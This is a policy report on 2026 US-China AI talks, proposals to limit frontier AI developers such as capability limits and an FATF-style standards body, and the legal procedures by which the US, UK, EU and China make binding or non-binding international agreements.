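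According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, both governments then confirmed that they would hold the next dialogue on 27 November, after preparing its agenda and list of participants in online and in-person meetings. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, still described the dialogue as due that month. Both articles came out before the 27th, so they can't confirm that the dialogue took place. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working.

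### Why the Treasury leads the talks

Finance ministers don't usually negotiate about AI accidents, but Bessent does because he leads US relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent and He Lifeng already met regularly about tariffs, and adding AI to those meetings gave the two governments a working forum with direct access to both presidents.

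The arrangement also ties AI safety to trade. In September the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, from 10 November to January 2027. If the truce collapses, officials may cancel the meetings where they were supposed to discuss AI. A separate incident channel, with its own staff and written terms, would be easier to keep open during a trade dispute, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

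Bessent's department, the Treasury, negotiates about Chinese AI and also restricts it. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury's dual role may strengthen Bessent's negotiating position, since he can offer to relax a rule his own staff wrote. It may also make Chinese officials suspect that any question about a model's safety is really a question about its capabilities.

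CAISI, the US national AI institute, is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China. Bessent takes a harder line, and in November he publicly held the Commerce Department responsible for not blacklisting a company at the centre of a chip-smuggling investigation. He has since said that the whole cabinet follows the president's instructions, but the CAISI staff who could tell him whether an incident report is plausible work for a department he has been arguing with.

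### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions he gave of it. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

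The promise about major operations differs from the promise about "any military decisions". If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack complies with the first promise because a human launched the operation, but it would probably break the second because no person took part in choosing the targets.

VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but doesn't confirm it, because the account doesn't mention military decisions.

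An oral promise can still bind a state. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but under Article 3 this does not affect the legal force of unwritten agreements. Presidents can commit their countries by virtue of their office, so Trump and Xi could have made a binding agreement in conversation if they both meant to. Without a text, nobody outside the room can show that they meant to be bound or which of Bessent's versions they accepted.

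An earlier understanding, reached in Lima in November 2024, covers less than the Shenzhen one but is easier to prove. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The only public record from Shenzhen is one minister's recollection on television, but a later official can quote the Lima statement to a Chinese counterpart.

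Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a human slows decisions, so each side has a reason to shorten the wait if it suspects that the other has done so. Liao also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make. Both of Bessent's versions would allow a human to approve every recommendation within seconds, which would leave that person with very little control.

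Checking such a promise would be very hard. Satellite images can be used to count missiles, but they can't show whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it. The understanding may still be useful because it gives officers on both sides a reason to object to a fully automatic system, but neither government could rely on it in a crisis.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China catch up. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider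 relationship, again without details or a timeline. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

### Three governments, three forums

Other countries have little influence over a deal between the United States and China, though an accident in either country could harm them. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain was ready to lead efforts to set international AI standards. He offered to act as an "honest broker" and promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to the Otago Daily Times. He also said that elected governments, not technology companies, should make the fundamental decisions on AI.

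Trump used his speech to the UN that month to promote the name "super intelligence". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit with Xi that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Three days after the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted the UN to play the central role in AI governance while continuing to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

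Britain, China and the United States each prefer a way of negotiating that suits them. Britain prefers the G20, which it will chair. China prefers the UN, where it can find many allies. The United States prefers bilateral talks, where it can use its control over chips.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham later told a committee of MPs that he wanted leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles, each of which would require something different of a government:

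| Principle | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|
| Humans stay in control of AI systems and can spot problems and intervene | Set technical requirements that developers can meet and inspectors can test |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents | Make reporting a legal duty and give an agency the power to receive reports |
| Independent experts assess how well companies manage risks | Give the experts access to unreleased models and company records |
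| AI benefits the public, including in science and medicine | Mostly spend money, since this is hard to write as a rule |

The UK AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the Miami summit. If it does, governments will have nearly a year to negotiate before they meet in Manchester. The Council of Europe needed about twice that long for its AI convention, but the G20's texts are political declarations and don't need ratification. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or weaken it until it contained no new commitments.

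American opposition to global governance is therefore the largest obstacle. Burnham's best answer to it may be the technical standards. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, so his government evidently doesn't object to all shared testing methods. Washington might accept a shared procedure for measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack if the agreement let each country decide what to do with the results. Such an agreement would give governments better information, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

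Britain also has to show that it can do at home what it asks of other countries. According to Burnham's office, officials have told AI leaders that Britain expects "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, and Burnham has offered the UK AISI's help in evaluating them. He has asked the companies to cooperate but has not announced a legal duty. A new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, could decide whether to propose one.

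### Four proposals that would limit developers

The proposals that go further than the compact differ in what they would restrict:

| Proposal | What it would limit | Main powers a government would need |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on superintelligence | The most capable systems, before anyone builds them | To prohibit some research, inspect data centres and punish violations |
| Pacing by law | The speed at which developers advance | To require tests and audits, and to delay training or release |
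| Capability limits | How far AI may surpass people before developers prove their safeguards | To measure unreleased models and stop a developer at the limit |
| A standards body with peer review | Countries with weak oversight | To regulate developers, admit foreign assessors and restrict trade |

### A ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence include Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could hardly keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported.

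*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Lawmakers would find it hard to ban superintelligence directly, because nobody has built it and there is no agreed test for it. If they wait until a system is plainly superintelligent, the ban comes too late. The paper therefore proposes to prohibit the steps that lead to it, such as using AI systems to improve other AI systems at machine speed, and to require developers to obtain licences for the most capable models.

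This makes the ban easier to enforce but much broader. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a rule against AI that improves AI would disrupt ordinary work at every large AI company. Regulators would have to decide how much automated research to allow, and they would need access to a company's internal systems to measure it. Supporters can reply that a narrower rule would still allow the most dangerous form of AI development.

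Critics also object that a ban would help whichever rival ignored it. Supporters can answer by proposing a joint ban, which would work only if each country could detect cheating in time.

### Pacing

Amodei's second essay on pacing, from November 2026, proposes principles for legislation. According to IBTimes UK, these cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Unlike a ban, pacing sets no final limit on what developers may build.

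An American law would slow only the companies under American jurisdiction, and Trump has said that he won't put on the brakes while China is behind. The law could still help with part of this problem, because a president can't offer to slow American developers in return for Chinese restraint without the legal power to slow them. Congress could make the strictest limits take effect only when the president certified that China had accepted similar ones.

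A conditional law would do nothing about racing between American companies until its condition was met. But Congress could require tests, audits and independent evaluators for all of them without waiting for a treaty. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a common rule on speed cuts the risk far more than restraint by one lab, so a law that bound every American developer could help even before China joined. How much it helped would depend on how close Chinese developers were to American ones.

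Someone also has to choose the speed, and a regulator that measured progress badly could hold back harmless products while a company made its most dangerous advances internally.

### Capability limits and how to measure them

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

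Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. A better model might give it a probability of 1/5, for a perplexity of 5. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it gives a single number that companies can compare if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

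Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

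Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models beat people at predicting the next token. Crossing the human level on this scale therefore doesn't show whether a system could outwit its overseers. Negotiators would have to study what models at each perplexity level can do, set the limits accordingly, and revise those limits as training methods changed.

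One answer is to combine several measures, such as perplexity, the computing power used in all stages of training, and tests of skill at hacking and AI research. A developer would have to stop when it reached the limit on any of them. This would be harder to game but would also give companies more to dispute. A company that designs and runs its own tests has an interest in a low score, so an outside body would need access to the model and the right to choose the questions.

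The proposal starts with companies, which can act faster than governments. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and any of them could leave the agreement if a rival got ahead. A government could solve both problems by authorising and enforcing the agreement. An agreement among American companies would still need a Chinese counterpart.

### A standards body modelled on the rules for banks

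In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, Robert Trager proposed creating an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which leads international work against money laundering.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, created the FATF in 1989 without a treaty. It works in four steps:

1. The members agree on standards, which are recommendations and not international law.
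2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own banks.
3. Teams of experts from other countries visit to check the law and how well it works.
4. The FATF publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere treat business with those countries as risky.

The last step, listing, puts pressure on countries to follow the recommendations. Moving money becomes slower and more expensive for a listed country, although no court has ruled against it. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt the required laws against financing terrorism.

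*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Participating states would stop importing goods made using AI from uncertified countries and stop selling them specialised AI chips. Each government would keep control over its own developers, so foreign inspectors would examine how the national regulator works and would not need to study every secret in a company's code.

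Such a body could easily become a way for strong countries to discipline weak ones, because the United States and China develop the most dangerous systems and both are too important to cut off. FATF assessors, for example, criticised the United States in 2016 for failing to record who really owns companies. Congress passed a law to correct this, which became law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped applying the resulting reporting rule to American companies. The United States faced few consequences for either the delay or the reversal.

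Peer review did help put the problem on Congress's agenda, however, and the United States and China both belong to the FATF and accept visits from its assessors. This is a useful precedent because Washington rejects "global governance" and Beijing distrusts American inspectors. A similar body for AI would probably have its greatest effect by spreading minimum rules to the many countries that may host large data centres, leaving careless developers with fewer places to go. It would influence the United States and China mainly through publicity and through each country's interest in seeing the other's regulator examined.

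The assessors would also need standards worth checking. FATF reviews come years apart, but AI companies' models change faster than banks' records, so an AI version would have to review the main developers' home countries much more often, perhaps using experts from the national AI institutes. A government could probably join such a body without a treaty, as governments did with the FATF, but it would need new legislation to meet the body's standards.

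## Who can commit a country to an agreement?

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng led the 2026 AI talks between the United States and China, but neither man's office automatically gives him the power to make treaties. Whether a promise from either would bind his country depends on international law, which determines whose promises other states may rely on, and on domestic law, which determines who must approve the promise first.

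### Whose signature counts abroad

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make a treaty without showing full powers, the document that authorizes someone to act for a state. Without full powers, ambassadors can only adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they serve, and delegates to a conference can only adopt a text there. Adopting a text settles its wording without binding any country. Anyone else needs full powers, unless the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that those states meant to do without them.

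That exception could matter for Bessent. If he signed a binding agreement on AI incidents without full powers, China could argue that both governments had treated him as entitled to sign. A careful Chinese official would still ask for the document, because an argument based on past practice would be unreliable after an accident.

Specialist ministers routinely sign treaties under full powers. Shabana Mahmood, then Britain's justice secretary, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 with authority from the foreign secretary. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, signed it for the EU with authority from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

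### Three American routes to a binding agreement

The US Constitution describes one way to make a treaty. The president negotiates it, two-thirds of the senators present consent, and the president then ratifies it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48.

US presidents mostly avoid submitting agreements to the Senate as treaties, which need a two-thirds vote. The legal scholars Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith estimated in 2018 that about 94 per cent of US international agreements were *executive agreements*, which are binding but don't need that vote.

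Congress approves many executive agreements by a simple majority in each house, either before or after they are negotiated. The Senate passed the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38 in 1993, five votes short of the two-thirds majority it would have needed as a treaty.

A president can also make an agreement on his own constitutional authority. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its manual for diplomats, traces this authority to the president's powers to represent the nation abroad, recognise foreign governments, command the armed forces and see that the laws are carried out. Such an agreement must not conflict with an act of Congress.

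Nobody knows exactly how far the president's own authority extends. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements that settled claims against foreign governments but has said little about agreements on other subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Since October 2023 the State Department has most often cited statutes as the basis for executive agreements, but it has relied on the president's authority alone for several, including a security agreement with Ukraine and an agreement with Estonia on protecting classified information. A president could probably use similar grounds to defend a promise to exchange AI warnings.

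A pact to limit military AI would be harder for a president to defend if made without Congress. A 1961 arms control law, as later amended, bars commitments that would limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes a law. Whether an AI model counts as an armament is unsettled, but opponents could argue that a model that chooses targets does.

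An earlier treaty can also support an executive agreement. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over American troops, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements. If the Senate approved a general treaty on AI incidents, the president could update its technical details by executive agreement, provided the treaty authorised this.

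Government lawyers choose among these routes case by case. The State Department's manual lists eight factors for them to consider, including how much risk the agreement creates for the whole country, whether it would affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation, what Congress prefers and how quickly the government needs the agreement.

### What an American agency can't sign alone

An agency needs written approval from the State Department before it negotiates a significant agreement, or even holds exploratory talks about one. This process is called the *Circular 175 procedure*, after a 1955 department circular. The officials who want the agreement send the secretary of state, or a delegate, a memorandum with a draft text and a legal analysis. The department's lawyers, its congressional staff and other interested agencies must clear the memorandum. Officials also need permission to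 sign, which they can request together with permission to negotiate or later. Ending an agreement requires authorisation too.

Under the Case-Zablocki Act (U.S. Code, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*), nobody may sign an international agreement for the United States without first consulting the secretary of state.

An agency can't avoid the rule by signing in its own name or by calling the document a memorandum. The State Department's lawyers decide whether a text is binding, using criteria in the federal regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023). They look at whether both sides meant to create legal obligations, how important the arrangement is and how precise its promises are. The regulation lists continuing scientific or technical cooperation, including the exchange of information,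 as an example of an arrangement that may be important enough. A promise to report AI incidents within 72 hours would also be precise, so an agency that wanted it to be non-binding would have to say so in the text.

CAISI needs further approval because it is part of the Commerce Department. The department's internal order *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992) forbids staff to start negotiating an international agreement without permission from a senior department official or the head of their operating unit, which for CAISI is NIST. The department's general counsel must receive the proposal at least 60 days before signing and send the text to the State Department at least 50 days before signing. Staff need the general counsel's written advice before making even an oral commitment.

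The order doesn't apply to discussions that aren't meant to produce an agreement, or to negotiations that another agency leads. CAISI's engineers can therefore advise Bessent's team on what counts as a serious incident without starting the 60-day process.

These controls protect the US government from its own officials more than they protect foreign governments. If an official with full powers signed an agreement without completing the State Department's paperwork, the agreement would still be valid, because under the regulations a violation doesn't affect an agreement's legal force.

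Before an American official signs a binding agreement in two languages, a government language officer must certify that both versions have the same meaning in every substantive respect. This requirement could become important in talks with China. For example, a text that used "super intelligence" in English and "AI" in Chinese would need a shared definition before it could be signed.

### What Congress gets to see

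Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were increasingly making commitments without the Senate, and sometimes without telling Congress. The original act covered only binding agreements. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended it to *qualifying non-binding instruments*. These are arrangements with foreign governments or other foreign bodies that could significantly affect US foreign policy, or that a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks to see.

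Every month, the secretary of state must now send congressional leaders and the two committees the texts, the legal authority for each, and a description of any new law needed to carry it out. The department must also publish most texts within about four months. The department cited the president's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy as the only legal basis for every non-binding instrument it had reported by July 2026.

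The amendments leave gaps that matter for AI:

| Arrangement | Would Congress automatically receive the text? |
|---|---|
| Published summaries of the September 2026 summit | Probably not, because general outcomes of senior officials' meetings are usually exempt if published within 30 days |
| A G20 declaration such as Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Probably not, for a similar reason |
| A detailed non-binding plan for a US-China incident channel | Yes, if it is significant enough |
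| The same plan, made under the Pentagon's or an intelligence agency's authority | No |
| The spoken understanding reached in Shenzhen about AI in war | Yes, if it is binding; otherwise unclear |

The uncertainty about Shenzhen arises because the act requires officials to write down a binding oral agreement but has no similar requirement for a non-binding one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could settle this by amending the act. Agreements on military subjects aren't automatically exempt from reporting. For example, the State Department has reported a non-binding political understanding between several countries on the responsible military use of AI.

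The chair or senior minority member of either committee can also bring a non-binding instrument under the act by requesting it in writing, unless the military or intelligence exemption applies. In April 2025 the Senate committee's senior Democrat used this power to request the arrangements for detaining deported people in El Salvador, and the secretary of state later supplied the text. These members could likewise request the details of an AI incident channel once the two governments had written them down.

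### Britain: ministers decide and Parliament can object

British ministers negotiate and sign treaties under the *royal prerogative*, powers that once belonged to the monarch. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires a minister to lay a signed treaty before both Houses of Parliament, with an explanation, and wait 21 sitting days before ratification. If neither House objects in that time, the government may ratify the treaty.

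If the House of Lords alone objects, the government can still ratify after explaining why. An objection from the House of Commons starts another 21-day period, and the Commons can keep objecting, so in theory it can block a treaty indefinitely. But the act doesn't guarantee a debate or a vote. A government with a majority controls most of the Commons timetable, and its opponents may struggle to get a vote before the period ends. In exceptional cases, a minister can ratify without waiting for the 21 days.

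The act covers only agreements that are binding under international law. The UK AISI can therefore exchange test results under a non-binding memorandum that Parliament never receives. The institute is part of a government department and has no treaty power of its own, so a binding agreement would need a minister's decision and the Foreign Office's treaty procedure.

### The EU: who may act depends on the subject

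Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union divides the work among the EU's institutions. For an agreement on civilian AI, the usual steps are:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council authorises them and chooses a negotiator.
2. Once there is a text, the Council authorises someone to sign it.
3. The European Parliament gives or refuses consent, if the agreement covers a field where Parliament shares lawmaking power with the Council.
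4. The Council takes the final decision to join.

Before the EU joins an agreement, lawyers must settle whether it can act alone. The EU has exclusive power to make agreements that could affect its common rules, and the AI Act contains many of them. But each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The EU could probably make a 72-hour promise about commercial models on its own, but one that also covered military systems would probably need the member states to join. National ratification can take years. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, still lacked several national ratifications eight years later, although most of it already applied provisionally.

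The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, is part of the Commission. It can advise negotiators and work with institutes abroad, but it can't commit the EU. The Commission itself has lost two court cases over agreements it made without the Council. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to make a binding agreement with the United States on enforcing competition law, because only the Council had the power to make it. In 2016 the court ruled that the Commission also needed the Council's approval before signing a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland. If the AI Office wanted to exchange incident reports with CAISI, calling the arrangement non-binding wouldn't remove the need for the Council's approval.

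### China: one treaty law and several ministries

China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties allows agreements in the name of the country, the government or a single ministry. The State Council, China's cabinet, decides on negotiating and signing the first two kinds. A ministry can make an agreement within its own field, but it needs the State Council's approval if the subject is especially important or involves another ministry's powers.

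An AI incident agreement would involve several Chinese government bodies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, the industry ministry oversees much of the technology sector, the commerce ministry takes part in talks with the United States, and the foreign ministry manages treaty procedure. A binding text would therefore probably go to the State Council. It would also need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature, if it conflicted with Chinese law, if it was a major political treaty, or if the two countries had agreed to require ratification.

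He Lifeng would need full powers from the premier or the foreign minister to sign an agreement for the Chinese government. The more important decision would come earlier, from the Communist Party, because China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law places foreign policy under its central leadership. Once Xi has approved an agreement, the legislature is unlikely to reject it. By contrast, a US president can favour an agreement and still fail to get it through the Senate.

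### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's AI convention has tested several of these procedures at once. In 2019 a committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible, and in 2022 a second committee took over to draft it. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 member states drafted the treaty with the EU, observers including the United States, Canada and Japan, and other countries such as Australia, Israel and Uruguay. China is not listed as a participant and has not signed.

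Negotiators compromised to attract so many governments. Each party can either apply the convention's rules to private companies or address the risks by other means. Norway declared that it would apply the rules directly, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. GPPi expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit its effect.

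The agreement had ten signatories on the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, including the United States, Britain and the EU (Eunews, 2024). The EU took another 20 months to ratify it, and was the only party to have done so by late October 2026. The European Parliament's vote in March 2026 allowed the Council to take the final decision, according to dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*.

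The Council of Europe counts all seven G7 countries among the convention's signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. None of the EU's 27 member states had signed separately. This makes it harder for the convention to enter into force, because three of the five necessary ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't one. Unless some EU countries join separately, those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

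The convention takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, according to the Council of Europe. If four more signatories, including three member states, had ratified it on 15 December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

Some delays have causes other than parliamentary procedure. Britain's review period of 21 sitting days usually takes five or six weeks when Parliament is in session, yet Britain had not ratified the convention more than two years after signing it. Ministers decide when that period starts, and they may be waiting for domestic rules or have other priorities. In the United States, approving the convention as a treaty would require a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the government that signed it has since left office.

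Competition may also be part of the reason. Portfolio suggests that governments are wary of a treaty that could narrow their choices over time, especially if their competitors don't accept similar obligations at the same pace. A country can sign and get credit for supporting human rights while it waits to see whether anyone else ratifies. If every country waits, the treaty never takes effect. Even in a US-China agreement, each side could wait for the other to complete its approval first.

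### Sending the 72-hour promise through Washington

The 72-hour incident promise could take any of the American routes, or it could remain non-binding:

| Route | How soon it could take effect | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Usually many months after signing; New START, a nuclear arms treaty, took ten | Give the notice that the treaty requires |
| Congress approves the finished text | Probably months after signing | Give notice, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal |
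| Congress authorises such agreements in advance | Possibly weeks after signing, once the law exists | The same |
| President's own authority | On signature, after State Department review | Give notice |
| Non-binding arrangement | On signature or a chosen date | Stop at any time |

The State Department tries to complete its review within 30 days, so a president who moved quickly could have a binding agreement in force about a month after officials had a draft. In a close precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement took effect on the day the two foreign ministers signed it, without a Senate vote.

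The president can promise alone to report an incident within 72 hours of the government learning of it, because officials would already have the information they need. If the 72 hours begin when a developer discovers the incident, the president probably needs an act of Congress that requires companies to report. Without one, the United States would depend on companies reporting voluntarily to avoid breaching the agreement.

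US Senate approval of a treaty has not stopped presidents from withdrawing from it. The Senate voted 93 to 5 in 1988 to approve the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of their case without deciding whether he had needed the Senate's consent.

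The Paris climate agreement shows how quickly the American position can change. President Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again, all within ten years.

Congress can make withdrawal harder. A law passed in 2023 bars the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested it in court, but it gives allies more assurance than a notice period does. Congress can also make an agreement more durable by passing legislation to carry it out. If Congress required companies to report serious incidents to the US government, that duty would survive a president's decision to stop telling China about them, and a successor could resume the exchange quickly.

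For the 72-hour promise, advance authorisation seems the best of these routes. Congress could approve a narrow class of incident-warning agreements, set conditions for protecting sensitive information and require the president to submit each text before it took effect. The Congressional Research Service (2023) calls this "report-and-wait". Some report-and-wait laws let an agreement take effect unless Congress passes a disapproving resolution in time, while others require Congress to approve it. Congress has used the model mostly for trade agreements but has also applied it to non-binding instruments.

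Letting an agreement go ahead unless Congress disapproves is faster than requiring approval, but it gives Congress less control. In 2015 Congress gave itself time to review the nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States regarded as non-binding. Opponents had a majority in the Senate but couldn't get the 60 votes needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote, so the deal went ahead. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

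### The dispute over informal agreements

In a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States praised non-binding arrangements for their flexibility and "minimal procedural or other requirements". These qualities worry critics, but they are an advantage for AI agreements because two institutes may need to revise a list of dangerous capabilities several times before even one legislature could approve a treaty on the same subject.

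The critics complain that governments now use the informal route for much more than technical lists. The State Department's reports under the Case-Zablocki Act include the Islamabad memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026.

The public can't always read these texts. In February 2026 the State Department announced 11 new frameworks or memoranda on critical minerals and listed 10 earlier ones, but it didn't release the texts. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued to obtain them.

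Reporting to Congress has also been patchy. The State Department reported 311 binding agreements and qualifying non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *International Commitments* (2026) that these reports needed to be more timely and complete.

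Lawfare is also suing the State Department for failing to publish agreements (Anderson, 2026, *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*). On 31 August 2026, a federal court rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss the case. The judge accepted that a publisher can sue when the government doesn't provide information that the law requires it to disclose. Courts have often refused to hear challenges to the president's foreign policy, but this ruling could give outsiders a way to obtain the text of a future AI arrangement, provided no exemption covers it.

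The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that telling Congress about an agreement is not the same as getting its consent. Congress may receive a non-binding text only after the arrangement has started. By then, objecting means asking the president to break his word to another government. Supporters can reply that a non-binding arrangement can't change American law, and that Congress can still refuse to fund it.

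Critics also point out that a successor can drop an informal promise without breaking international law, which weakens the promise even while Trump is in office. Chinese officials know that his term ends in January 2029, and they may hesitate to reveal an embarrassing accident under an arrangement that could soon end. But legal form is only part of what makes a promise last. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding text on security and human rights in Europe, has outlasted the binding missile treaty that Trump left.

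An agreement between countries to warn each other about AI accidents may survive without much legal protection, because each country benefits from the warnings. But a limit on how fast companies may develop AI would have powerful opponents at home, as developers that had given up months of revenue would press each new president to lift it. If the limit rested on an informal understanding, a president could do so on the first day in office.

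## What may national AI institutes do with foreign partners?

National AI institutes do almost all their foreign work under non-binding arrangements, which are quick to make and change. But a partner gains little unless the institute has staff, money, access to models and permission to share what it finds. During 2026 the American institute lost influence, while Congress considered bills that would both strengthen it and restrict its choice of partners.

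### What each institute may do now

The Commerce Department set up CAISI inside NIST, but Congress has still not formally authorised it, as FedScoop reports in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI so relies on NIST's general powers, which include cooperating with foreign measurement institutes and hosting guest researchers.

The UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis either. Ministers can approve a non-binding memorandum without new legislation. Like CAISI, the UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

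The EU AI Office is a regulator through which the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and impose fines under the AI Act. The Office has less freedom to work with foreign partners, because the Commission may need the Council's approval even for a non-binding text. The Commission does make some technical arrangements itself, including one with Singapore on AI safety in November 2024.

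| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NIST's general powers | Ministers' general powers | A 2024 Commission decision and the AI Act |
| Memoranda | Non-binding, after departmental review | Non-binding, with ministers' approval | Technical arrangements, through the Commission |
| Testing unreleased models | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | The AI Act gives it some power to require access |
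| Exchanging staff | Through NIST's guest programmes | Through secondments | Under the Commission's rules for seconded experts |
| Sharing a company's secrets | On terms the developer has accepted | On terms the developer has accepted | With foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |

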